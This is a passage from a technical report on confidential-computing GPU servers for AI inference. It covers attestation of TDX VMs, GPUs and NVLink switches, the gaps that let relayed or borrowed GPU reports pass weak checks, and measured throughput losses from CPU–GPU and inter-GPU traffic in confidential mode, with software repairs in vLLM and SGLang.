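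An Intel TDX quote has a 64-byte field that can hold the hash in step 6, according to *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026).

Step 7 matters most because the tool that checks the devices is itself a program. If the operator could replace it with one that always prints "success", steps 2 to 5 would be worthless. The VM's measurements must therefore cover the tool, and also the GPU driver, which holds the session keys. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, NVIDIA's attestation checks the GPU's firmware but does not directly check the kernel driver. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Secure Boot, which allows only signed GPU drivers to load. This blocks forged drivers, but the key service still needs the VM's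 measurements to identify which signed version is running.

In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool generates one random nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, and a remote key service cannot verify when the tool generated them. The service could check freshness itself if the VM derived both nonces from the one in step 1. The tool's built-in policies are fixed, so a model owner who wants stricter rules has to apply them separately.

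A Blackwell server needs a different check. Switch reports require a switch that supports Protected PCIe, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide, so step 4 does not apply to a B300. The lack of switch reports is less serious there because the links are encrypted and the switches no longer handle plaintext, but it still leaves the hospital with less evidence about the topology.

Giving the weight key to the whole VM may expose it to an administrator, who in Kubernetes clusters can often use ordinary management commands to open a session inside a confidential VM. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) instead releases keys only to an attested application. Its key service runs in its own TEE, which the user attests before giving it a policy. The service checks the VM and the GPU, then issues a signing key to a module in the VM's kernel. It releases the decryption keys only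 after the module has hashed the running application and signed the result. The VM's kernel also has memory dumps disabled, so an administrator cannot simply copy the keys out. Schambach and colleagues tested this design with a single H200, so they did not have to verify links between GPUs.

### How a borrowed GPU passes a careless check

Intel runs a verification service that combines a TDX quote with reports from up to eight GPUs. According to Intel (2026), the service checks the quote itself, forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's service, and returns both results in one signed token. One field in the token gives an overall pass or fail for the GPUs. That field covers only the reports in the request, so a policy that checks only this field would not notice if one of eight GPUs were left out. Each result also includes the device's identity, so a careful verifier would confirm that the results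 come from eight different GPUs.

Even if a token contains eight identities and a valid quote, it does not prove that the GPUs are attached to the VM. Intel's client collects the VM's evidence and the GPU evidence independently, and the GPU may be in a local or remote server. According to the news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's GPU reports are not tied to a particular VM. The TEE.fail researchers, who had extracted a CPU's attestation key, exploited this by using a valid report from another GPU.

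The encrypted session between the driver and the GPU provides the missing binding. Suppose a dishonest host shows the VM a fake GPU and forwards its attestation request to a genuine one in server B. The genuine GPU signs a perfectly good report. But the driver also has to agree on a secret with the device, using SPDM, and the device signs its part of that exchange. The host has two options:

- It can substitute its own public value. The signature then fails, and the driver refuses the connection.
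- It can forward the exchange unchanged. The driver and the genuine GPU then share a secret that the host cannot work out, so the host can only pass along encrypted data.

In the second case, the genuine GPU does all the computation remotely, so the relay gains the host nothing on the PCIe side. This protection depends on the driver checking that the same device signed both the exchange and the attestation report. The GPU's location can still matter, particularly in Protected PCIe, where anyone who taps NVLink could read the activations.

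The hospital does not take part in that session, so it has to trust the driver, and its evidence about the driver comes from the VM's quote. An attacker with a stolen CPU attestation key can forge a quote that claims an honest driver is running, then add borrowed GPU reports. Putting a hash of the GPU reports in the quote does not prevent this, because the attacker can put any hash there.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking the VM's attestation to a second source of evidence, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records what a machine loaded as it started. A verifier could then confirm that both sets of evidence came from the same physical machine, which would prevent an outsider from combining good reports from several machines. The design relies on the infrastructure provider as its second root of trust, so it would do much less for a hospital that wants to keep its cloud provider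 out than for one that trusts the provider but worries about impostors.

### The program that controls the switches

On a shared B300 server, customers depend on the host's Fabric Manager to keep their partitions apart. According to Yin and Wang's *The Serialized Bridge*, a customer can check the VM's quote, the GPU reports, and whether each GPU is in confidential mode and ready. The VM can also see whether its NVLink connections are healthy and how they appear to be arranged. But the customer cannot verify the Fabric Manager program, its configuration, or the routing tables it loads into the switches. A healthy link shows that traffic gets through, but it does not rule out routes to other destinations.

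Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode appear to avoid this problem. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* for the verification tool lists Fabric Manager and the switch driver among the software to install with the tool. If the customer's VM runs Fabric Manager, the VM's measurements can cover it. This matters because traffic between Hopper GPUs is unencrypted and a hostile Fabric Manager could misroute it.

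On a B300, NVLink encryption limits the damage a hostile Fabric Manager can do. If it sent the hospital's activations to another customer's GPU, that GPU should receive only ciphertext. The program could still cut links, put the wrong GPUs in a partition, or gather some information from the volume and timing of the traffic.

The encryption would not help if Fabric Manager could get a working key issued to a GPU outside the hospital's VM. NVIDIA's white paper does not rule this out, so Fabric Manager should stay on the hospital's list of trusted components until NVIDIA documents how the GPUs in a VM identify one another.

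Yin and Wang suggest three repairs. Each would leave some work to do.

| Proposed repair | What the hospital could then check | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Run Fabric Manager in its own attested VM | Which program and settings control the switches | The switches would have to refuse commands from anything else on the host |
| Sign the routing tables | Where the switches send traffic from the hospital's GPUs | The tables could change after the check, and might reveal other customers' arrangements |
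| Attest device interfaces, as TDISP does | Whether the host can still alter a device's connection to the VM | TDISP covers a device's interface to a VM, so the switches' routes would need something further |

Routing tables would be the most direct evidence if the switches themselves signed them and included the verifier's nonce. A signed table would show how the switch is actually configured, which matters because an approved program can still load a bad configuration. Until there is a fix, Yin and Wang want platforms to tell customers that they depend on the host's control software.

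### Towards one report for the whole machine

Attesting a server with many devices currently takes a separate request and signed answer for each device, and the verifier has to work out how the answers fit together. In *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), who work at Microsoft and NVIDIA, propose a standard way to combine the answers. They submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose RATS group develops standards for remote attestation.

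In their design, each device signs a report containing the same nonce. Untrusted software collects the reports and gives each a label, such as "env.gpu.5". A trusted component of the server, such as its security chip, then signs a list that pairs each label with a hash of the corresponding report. The collector could try to cheat in several ways:

- If it removes GPU 5's report but leaves the label on the signed list, the verifier sees that a report is missing.
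- If it leaves GPU 5 out of both, the bundle is consistent. The verifier needs a separate record of what the server should contain in order to notice.
- If it labels a GPU from another server as GPU 5, the device's signature is valid but its identity is wrong. The verifier again needs a trusted record, this time of which identity belongs to which label.

The signed list therefore cannot replace an inventory of the server. Sun and colleagues also state that their format does not prove which physical slot a device is in or prevent an attacker from relaying messages over the bus. They do not cover attestation by a customer's VM, so the format would help an operator checking its own servers more than the hospital.

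Another IETF draft, *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), is closer to the hospital's needs. It defines how to present evidence about a device attached to a confidential VM. It builds on SPDM, a standard from the industry body DMTF that allows up to 239 measurements per device. The evidence can also include a TDISP interface report, which a device provides only after locking its interface against changes by untrusted software. The format also covers older PCIe devices that cannot attest to themselves, but their entries only copy identification data, so a verifier should not treat them as proof of anything.

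Kostal and colleagues, from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, standardise the verifier's answer for a TDX VM with one or more GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The answer includes a public key for delivering secrets and a claim stating whether all the components are provably bound to one another. A key service should release its secrets only if every component is both bound and trusted. This is the right rule, but the binding claim is optional, and a verifier may set it to "unknown". A cautious key service should withhold its secrets if the claim is missing or unknown.

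The same draft assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. A model that uses tensor parallelism shares such data in every layer, so the draft's trust model doesn't cover the servers that the largest models need. The draft could certify eight GPUs that each run a small model separately, but a key service should not treat a "true" result as approval of the connections between them.

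NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs, so a service that accepts eight GPU reports at a time would need nine requests for the GPUs alone. Some NVIDIA switch units already have a central component that gathers the unit's measurements, and NVIDIA says the outside verifier communicates only with that component. As with the untrusted collector, a verifier would need to check the original signatures and the list of expected parts.

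In a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, set out to describe how the company attests a rack's GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. Their abstract lists difficulties including gaps in policy standards, inconsistent implementations, and binding separate components to prevent relay and substitution. It describes the remaining problems as ones the industry must solve together. NVIDIA's product page advertises confidential computing that "extends security across the full rack-scale platform". Both can be true, because a rack can encrypt its traffic before customers can fully verify how its parts are joined. But a buyer should ask for evidence of the binding as well as a list of protected devices.

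### Repairs, restarts and updates

Suppose GPU 5 fails and a technician replaces it with a new GPU, which has a different identity. If the verifier accepts only the original eight identities, it will refuse the repaired server until someone updates the inventory. If it accepts any genuine GPU, it will accept the repaired server, but it would also accept an unauthorised swap. The operator is most likely to update the inventory, but the hospital is trying not to trust the operator. An independent auditor or the server's manufacturer could approve replacements instead, though this would slow repairs.

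Kostal and colleagues require the platform to prevent the operator from adding a GPU while the VM is running, because their result describes the machine only at the moment the verifier collected its evidence. Any change requires a complete new check. Moving a running VM to another server raises a similar problem, which Poirier and colleagues do not cover because SPDM does not yet address it.

Restarts can cause failures even when there is no attack. Google Cloud reports a known fault in which one GPU measurement does not match its reference value. Rebooting from inside the VM does not clear it, so the operator has to stop the VM completely and start it again. Under pressure to restore service, an operator might ask the key service to ignore that measurement. The key service should refuse, because it cannot tell the known fault from a real change that affects the same measurement.

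A firmware update changes the measurements of a healthy GPU, so the verifier needs the new reference values before the first updated server starts. For a short time it may have to accept both versions. It should then stop accepting the old one, or an attacker could reinstall firmware whose flaws the update fixed. The verifier also needs to check that the CPU platform is up to date. In a sample result in the draft by Kostal and colleagues, the TDX part has a favourable overall status, but a more detailed field marks the platform as out of date and lists two Intel security advisories. A key service that reads only the overall status would miss this.

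Updates and restarts also depend on the verifiers being available. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token, so a repaired server cannot obtain its weight key. Intel offers a local GPU verifier that removes one of these live requests but still needs reference values and revocation information from NVIDIA.

Key services should also require a fresh check before each key release instead of relying on old results. The sample token from Kostal and colleagues remains valid for eight hours, which is long enough for someone to replace a GPU or restart the server with different firmware. The hospital can likewise ask for new evidence during the day and stop sending records if a check fails. But the model owner cannot take back the weight key once a VM has it, even if a later check fails.

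## Why does traffic between CPU and GPU slow confidential inference?

A GPU in confidential mode computes at almost exactly its normal speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang multiplied 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on a B300 and measured 0.998 of the speed they got with protection off. A chain of 96,000 multiplications, recorded so that the GPU could run it without contacting the CPU, took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. These results fit the view that Blackwell, like the H100, leaves its HBM unencrypted. One test of GPU memory speed showed a drop of about 9%, which Yin and Wang leave unexplained. Asad and Grunseid found HBM unaffected on the B200.

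Yet the same B300 lost between 13% and 28% of its throughput when it served language models under heavy load. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues had already traced the losses on Hopper mainly to transfers between CPU and GPU. The 2026 measurements distinguish three sources of delay in this traffic: slower transfers, a fixed overhead for each command or small copy, and copies that make the CPU wait.

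### Three costs at the CPU boundary

With one CUDA context, the session through which a program controls a GPU, large transfers from CPU memory to the B300 slowed from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s. An H200 reached 10.0 GB/s and an RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card without NVLink, reached about 11.5 GB/s, so a faster GPU does not help much.

The CPU has to encrypt everything that goes into the bounce buffer, but the bottleneck appears to be the GPU's small number of secure copy channels rather than encryption speed. When Yin and Wang disabled the processor's special AES instructions, two-way transfers fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, but disabling only the widest and fastest versions of those instructions slowed transfers by just 3.4%. Adding more streams, which are queues of GPU work within one context, made no difference on the RTX Pro 6000, while going from one context to 24 raised total throughput from about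 5 to 35 GB/s.

Standard programming advice is to "pin" memory, or fix it in place, so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly, but confidential mode makes pinned transfers slower than ordinary ones. On a B300, Verma and Drean found that pinned transfers fell from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s, while ordinary transfers fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s. They suspect that NVIDIA has not optimized the pinned path for confidential mode.

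Transfer speed matters little during decode because only a few kilobytes cross the boundary for each token. The fixed delay on each operation matters more. The CPU starts each GPU function with a command called a launch, and a single decode step can involve hundreds or thousands of launches. With confidential computing on, a launch on the B300 took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, and launching a function and waiting for its result took 55 instead of 14. On the H200, the same operations took about 2.0 and 2.6 times as long as normal.

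Small copies also incur a fixed delay. Reading 32 bytes back from a B300 took 40 microseconds instead of 17. At 12 GB/s, transferring 32 bytes takes about 3 nanoseconds, so nearly all of that time is preparation. Yin and Wang also estimate that preparing a copy to the GPU takes roughly 330 microseconds. They inferred this from CPU-side timings, and some of their other copies took only about 30 microseconds in total, so the estimate can't be assumed to hold for copies in general.

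### A decode step with a blocked readback

The third delay comes from the readback, when the CPU collects the tokens the GPU has chosen. The CPU sends these tokens to the user and uses them to check whether the answer is finished. The GPU has its own copy, so it can begin the next step before the CPU receives the tokens from the previous one.

Inference engines take advantage of this by making the copy asynchronous, so the CPU requests it and carries on with other work. In vLLM's *gpu model runner*, for example, a separate function waits for the copy when the program needs the result. In confidential mode, the request itself can block, so the CPU thread that made it cannot do anything else until the copy is complete.

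The diagram shows the effect, though not to scale. "Prepare 2" means preparing and launching step 2.

```
Confidential mode off

CPU   [prepare 2][prepare 3][prepare 4]
GPU   [  run 1  ][  run 2  ][  run 3  ]
Copy             [ token 1 ][ token 2 ]

Confidential mode on, with a blocked readback

CPU   [  wait for token 1  ][prepare 2][  wait for token 2  ][prepare 3]
GPU   [  run 1  ]                      [  run 2  ]
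Copy             [ token 1 ]                      [ token 2 ]
```

With the readback blocked, the GPU finishes a step and then sits idle while the CPU collects the token and prepares more work, whereas with protection off the GPU always has its next step ready.

Asad and Grunseid measured this slowdown with Qwen3-8B, a small model, in SGLang on one B200. With 64 conversations at once, the time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, and throughput fell by 39%. The share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts. Operators can use this pattern to diagnose the slowdown, since a GPU slowed by extra work would not draw less power.

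The loss was only 1.7% to 2.8% for a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, whose design forces SGLang to finish one step before preparing the next. That model had no overlap between steps to lose, which supports the blocked readback as the explanation for the larger loss.

### How the three studies measured it

| Study | Hardware | Main software | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s in one server | SGLang 0.5.13, vLLM 0.22 | Mostly one run per setting; five in each mode for a key multi-GPU result |
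| Yin and Wang | B300, RTX Pro 6000 and one H200 | vLLM, including version 0.22.1 on the H200 | One run for the main B300 figures; more on the RTX Pro 6000 |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s and eight H200s | vLLM 0.21 and 0.22, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | Generally one run per setting |

Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil. Both companies sell confidential computing, so all four have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable. But both pairs published large performance losses for default software, which makes bias towards flattering numbers less of a concern. The lack of repeated runs is a more serious problem. Asad and Grunseid estimate that a single run can be off by about 2 percentage points, so differences of that size mean little. All three studies used Intel TDX, and their comparisons generally turn on CPU memory protection and the GPU's confidential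 mode together.

The studies also report overhead in different ways. If each token takes 50% longer, throughput falls by a third. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) expresses the throughput gap as a percentage of the slower speed, which makes it look larger. Its 21.1% gap is a loss of 17.5% from normal speed. The table below gives every result as a loss from normal throughput, for one GPU and software without fixes specific to confidential mode.

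| GPU | Model and engine | Throughput loss | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Qwen3-8B, SGLang | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Nemotron 120B, SGLang, no overlap | 1.7–2.8% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM | 13% over a whole test, 26% in steady running | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Gemma 4 31B, vLLM, short requests | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| B300 | Gemma 4 31B, vLLM, long requests | 11% | Verma and Drean |
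| H200 | Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM | 11% | Yin and Wang |
| H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100 | Qwen3-30B | 17% | Wang and colleagues |

Much of this variation follows from simple arithmetic. If a step normally takes *t* milliseconds and confidential mode adds *c*, then:

throughput loss = c / (t + c)

An extra 2 milliseconds reduces throughput by a third when a step takes 4 milliseconds, but by only 9% when it takes 20. Larger models, longer texts and bigger batches lengthen the step and so reduce the loss. On an H200, Verma and Drean found a loss of 8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one. A faster GPU increases the loss because it shortens the step but leaves the added delay much the same. With the same model and workload, Yin and Wang's vLLM setup lost about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300.

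A lightly loaded server may lose almost no throughput. When Yin and Wang sent requests to a B300 at a fixed, modest rate, throughput fell by only 1.1%, because the GPU had time to spare. Wang and colleagues at Mozilla, averaging three trials at each load level, found that protection also lowered the load at which a server reached its limit. With protection, the Qwen model's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests and 0.84 requests per second, compared with 40 simultaneous requests and 1.01 per second without it. An operator who measures only at low load could therefore buy too few GPUs.

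### Launches or readbacks?

Asad and Grunseid disagree with Yin and Wang about what slows vLLM. The answer determines which part of the software needs fixing.

Asad and Grunseid blame launches. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with a batch of eight, and each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, an increase of 2.28. By default, vLLM uses CUDA graphs, which let the CPU start a recorded series of operations with one command. But it cuts the recording at every attention layer, so one step still needs many commands. Asad and Grunseid put the number at about 185, and their smaller tests suggested an extra 12 microseconds for each:

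185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

This is very close to the measured 2.28 milliseconds. However, the 185 comes at least partly from dividing that figure by 12 microseconds, so the match is not an independent check.

Yin and Wang traced the slowdown to small copies from CPU to GPU, not to kernel launches. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 with 128 conversations, and confidential mode raised the time per token from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. A profiler attributed almost all of the added time to 1,138 of these copies, about six per step. Each took an average of 1,389 microseconds, up from 32 without confidential mode.

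They excluded launches for two main reasons. First, the chain of 96,000 multiplications ran at full speed. This shows that the arithmetic is unaffected, but it is weak evidence about launches because the CPU started the whole chain with one command. Second, turning off CUDA graphs slowed the B300 equally with and without protection. But on the same type of GPU, Verma and Drean found that turning graphs off added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead. A third experiment, in which Yin and Wang recorded the whole step as one graph, is more convincing. This should have removed most of the launches, yet vLLM became slightly slower.

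Their own explanation also has a gap. Combining some of the small copies, or reusing the same memory for them, changed the time per token by at most 1 millisecond out of the missing 8.7. If the copies were slow in themselves, these changes should have helped more. A profiler counts all the time the CPU spends inside a call, including time spent waiting for earlier work to finish, so the copies may just be where the CPU waits. Only a change to vLLM's scheduling made a large difference, which again suggests that the blocked readback is responsible.

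The two accounts overlap, because Asad and Grunseid also blame the readback for the losses in SGLang. They cite their vLLM result a second time as an example of what happens without a readback repair, so they explain the vLLM loss in two ways.

Slow launches and blocked readbacks could also both be real causes, at different loads. In Asad and Grunseid's test, the GPU ran 185 commands in 4.51 milliseconds, or about 24 microseconds of work per command. If a protected launch takes about 26 microseconds, as on Verma and Drean's B300, the CPU cannot keep up. With a similar number of commands, Yin and Wang's GPU would have had about 116 microseconds of work per command, long enough for the CPU to send the next one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would mean that launches limit small models with few users, while blocked readbacks hurt busy servers more.

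Separating the causes would require testing one model in one version of vLLM on one GPU, with both small and large batches. The test would cover all four combinations of split graphs or a single full graph with the default or a repaired readback, running each several times with protection on and off. If launches are the main cause, the full graph should remove most of the loss with either readback, whereas if the readback is the main cause, repairing it should remove most of the loss with either graph setup. Testers could count the launches with protection off, when NVIDIA's profiling tools work normally.

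### Software repairs

CUDA graphs reduce the number of launches by grouping operations. In an artificial decode loop, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode made the GPU 2.41 times slower when the CPU launched every operation separately, but only 1.04 times slower when one graph contained them all. Real engines gain less because they split their graphs. In vLLM, graphs reduced the slowdown from 1.94 times to 1.50 times.

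The engine can give the blocking readback to a separate worker thread. The copy still blocks that thread, but the main thread can continue preparing the next step. In most of Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU tests, SGLang lost less than 1% with this repair, compared with 34% to 39% without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the larger loss was measured on an 8-billion-parameter model and the smaller one on a 72-billion-parameter model, which would have lost less anyway. They also report that the repair cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, roughly the smaller model's normal speed. Across ten combinations of input and output length, the larger model's median loss was 1.2% and its worst was 6.5%.

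Yin and Wang wrote a similar repair for vLLM in about 30 lines. With 512 conversations on a B300, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. The repair closed about half of the gap and reached 92% of unprotected throughput, though their abstract says it closed up to 92% of the gap. They lost access to the server before they could repeat the test, but the same idea improved throughput on an H200 by 6% to 7%.

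Synchronous scheduling is simpler, since vLLM already has a setting for it. The engine finishes a step, reads back the tokens, and only then prepares the next step. This normally wastes time, but in confidential mode on a B300, the engine had been doing the extra work of managing overlapping copies without getting any overlap. The setting raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, recovering 57% of the gap to the 4,522 reached without protection. When Yin and Wang used synchronous scheduling in both modes, protection reduced throughput by only about 1%.

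In a second series of tests with the same model and load, the setting recovered only about 22% of the loss. It made almost no difference with 512 conversations or on the H200. Operators should therefore test it on their own workload before adopting it.

Inference engines can also choose slower GPU code in confidential mode. They normally time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest, but confidential mode disables the usual timer to prevent side-channel leaks. NVIDIA fixed this by using another clock on the GPU. With this fix, a readback worker and wider use of CUDA graphs, NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server. Several of these results fall short of the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises. Part of the remaining loss may come from traffic between the GPUs.

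### Loading weights and restoring caches

Loading a model is the largest transfer a server makes, and every restart repeats it. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, whose files take up 59 GiB, onto a confidential B300 in several ways:

| Loading method | Time |
|---|---|
| vLLM's default loader | 287 seconds |
| Default file format, eight threads | 57 seconds |
| fastsafetensors, a faster loader | 36 seconds |
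| Eight CUDA contexts, kept open and reused | 20 seconds |
| The same, with contexts opened in advance and closed in the background | 8.4 seconds |

The last two methods work because each context adds transfer capacity. Opening and closing eight contexts takes about 9 seconds, so the fastest method does that work outside the measured time. This method suits a server that keeps its contexts ready, but a cold start would take longer.

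Yin and Wang call the difference between load times of 287 and 8.4 seconds a 34-fold slowdown, but confidential mode was on in both cases. At 11.3 GB/s, transferring the files would take less than 6 seconds, so most of the 287 seconds came from how the loader worked. Transferring a model the size of Kimi K3, at 1,561 GB, would take about 138 seconds through one protected context, compared with 28 seconds at normal speed. A server with several GPUs could load them in parallel and might finish sooner.

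An operator who switches between models on the same GPU regularly spends time loading them. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), found that throughput in this setting was 45% to 70% higher without confidential computing, and they attributed the difference mainly to encrypted model loading. An operator who expects to alternate between models would do better to keep each one on its own GPU.

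Moving the KV cache can cause similar delays. A server that runs out of HBM may move the cache of an inactive conversation to the confidential VM's memory and restore it when the user returns. In a B300 test that restored 1.1 GiB per request, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Slower transfers account for only about 84 milliseconds of this increase. Most of the increase seems to have come from cache transfers competing with the engine's routine copies for the same channel, since synchronous scheduling brought the wait down to 413 milliseconds.

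Moving less data also helps. vLLM was saving far more cache entries than it later restored. When Yin and Wang configured it to save only entries that had appeared at least twice, the amount of data it saved fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB. On the RTX Pro 6000, the wait for the first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds. The hospital would notice these delays most with long records. The 18.4 GB cache of a full-length Kimi K2.6 conversation would take 1.6 seconds to restore through one protected context, compared with a third of a second normally.

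### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. This produces text faster when the guesses are good, but it adds exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding increased the overhead on a single B300 from 21–26% to about 70%.

Speculative decoding can still be faster in confidential mode, even if its percentage overhead is higher. Suppose it normally cuts the time per token from 10 to 5 milliseconds. If confidential mode adds 25% without speculative decoding and 70% with it, the times become 12.5 and 8.5 milliseconds. Operators should therefore compare actual speeds in confidential mode rather than overhead percentages.

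### Have the repairs reached ordinary software?

TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own inference engine, had the most complete fixes by June 2026. It used a worker thread for readback and had replaced some pinned memory with ordinary memory. Verma and Drean measured overheads as low as about 1% with it.

The position for SGLang is less clear. NVIDIA tested version 0.5.12 and listed separate code changes for SGLang and FlashInfer alongside it, while Asad and Grunseid used a special branch and wrote that the readback repair was not yet standard. As of December 2026, the performance settings in SGLang's *environment variables* include no switch for confidential mode, though a repair that detects the mode automatically would not need one. General improvements may also help. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, turned on a new version of speculative decoding by default and removed one of the points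 where the CPU had to wait for the GPU, but the effect in confidential mode has not been measured.

vLLM appears to be further behind. The release notes for *v0.29.0*, from September 2026, list no repair for confidential mode. They do include wider use of full CUDA graphs and a correction to the setting that limits which cache entries vLLM saves, both of which could help. They also add more pinned copies for images and other media, which could make matters worse. The same release made a rewritten model runner the default for all models, so measurements from versions 0.21 and 0.22 may no longer apply. Verma and Drean reported early work of their own that cut the overhead for Gemma by 40% in some experiments.

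They also expected later NVIDIA drivers to include some of these repairs, so that engines would not need them. NVIDIA's benchmark used the same driver version as theirs, 595.71.05, and still relied on changes to SGLang and FlashInfer. Until TDISP can replace the bounce buffer, a buyer should ask which engine version and repairs a provider uses, and request measurements from that setup.

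## What does traffic between GPUs cost, and how should the model be split?

Software fixes can bring a confidential server with one GPU to within a few percent of its normal speed. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the GPUs also have to exchange partial results over NVLink. Confidential mode can reduce bandwidth for large transfers and may add a fixed delay to each exchange. Asad and Grunseid compared NVLink speeds with protection on and off on four B200s, and Verma and Drean did the same on B300s and H200s.

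### Lost bandwidth and added delay

*KernelSight-LM* (2026), which describes a simulator for inference, estimates the time for a ring all-reduce among N GPUs as:

time = start-up delay + 2(N − 1)/N × payload / bandwidth

Each message between GPUs has a start-up delay, which is nearly the same for small and large messages, and a transfer time that grows with the payload. Asad and Grunseid measured both.

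| Test on four B200s | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Write by copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Read by computing cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Write by computing cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| NCCL all-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −15.7% |
| NCCL all-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −12.8% |
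| Small write, median time | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | +10.8 µs |

The first four rows are presumably totals over all pairs of GPUs, since no single link is that fast. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for the two NCCL operations, but the speeds they list give losses of 15.7% and 12.8%. They explain the 10% figure by saying that NCCL overlaps transfers, which hides some of the slowdown. The recalculated losses are about as large as those for plain copies, so there is little sign that overlapping helps.

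Verma and Drean found that eight B300s kept 89% of their bandwidth for large transfers. For messages of up to 1 MB, each exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer.

Decode depends mostly on the delay because its messages are small. In the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, each all-reduce carries 16 KB per conversation, or 128 KB for a batch of eight. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) reports message sizes of 128 KB to 1 MB for its decode tests. According to *flash-comm* (2026), a 512 KB all-reduce on eight unprotected B300s takes 9.45 microseconds with an existing method and 6.58 with a newer one. An extra 10 to 15 microseconds would more than double either time.

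At 16 MB, the existing method takes about 53 microseconds. Losing 11% of the bandwidth would add less than 7 microseconds, so the delay would still matter more. The lost bandwidth would matter more only for the very large all-reduces of prefill. For the hospital's 10,000-token record, each all-reduce carries 164 MB, and the lost bandwidth would add roughly 65 microseconds.

### A decode step with 160 all-reduces

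The 70-billion-parameter model performs 160 all-reduces for each new token. If each one takes 10 to 15 microseconds longer:

- 160 × 10 microseconds = 1.6 milliseconds per token
- 160 × 15 microseconds = 2.4 milliseconds per token

A 500-token summary would therefore take 0.8 to 1.2 seconds longer. The lost bandwidth during prefill would add only about 0.01 seconds for the whole record.

The percentage of throughput lost depends on how long a step normally takes. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, cut the time of a small all-reduce on four unprotected GB200s from 11.0 to 2.37 microseconds. This reduced the time per token by 8.7% for a Llama model of the same size working on very long prompts. Saving 8.63 microseconds 160 times comes to 1.4 milliseconds, and if that is 8.7% of a step, the step originally took about 16 milliseconds. Adding 1.6 to 2.4 milliseconds to such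 a step would lower throughput by 9% to 13%. If the step took 5 milliseconds, the loss would be 24% to 32%.

Multiplying the number of all-reduces by the delay is crude, but it has worked reasonably well elsewhere. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) applies this method to an 8-billion-parameter model split between two GPUs over a network. The predicted saving from a faster connection was 7.4 milliseconds per token, and the measured savings were 7, 10 and 11 milliseconds for three versions of the model.

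### Is encryption responsible for the delay?

Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining multi-GPU slowdown to NVLink encryption. After they repaired the readback and used CUDA graphs, the confidential server was still slower, yet its GPUs showed higher utilization than normal, which they took as a sign of encryption work. But utilization figures usually count any time a program is running on the GPU, even if it is only waiting for data from another GPU, so other delays in the exchange could also explain the high utilization.

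Verma and Drean's Hopper measurements are harder to reconcile with this explanation.

| Measurement | Blackwell (B300) | Hopper (H200) |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink traffic in confidential mode | Encrypted | Plaintext |
| Extra delay per exchange, up to 1 MB | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |
| Bandwidth kept for large transfers | 89% | 94% |

Encryption therefore cannot cause Hopper's delay, and it probably adds no more than a microsecond or two to Blackwell's. Hopper also lost 6% of its bandwidth without encrypting anything, so encryption may account for only part of Blackwell's 11% loss. These results fit the claim in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that the link hardware encrypts at or near full speed.

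Verma and Drean instead blame a fixed setup overhead in the GPU's secure firmware each time the GPU starts an exchange. This plausibly explains the Hopper result, but the firmware is closed and they could not observe the cause directly.

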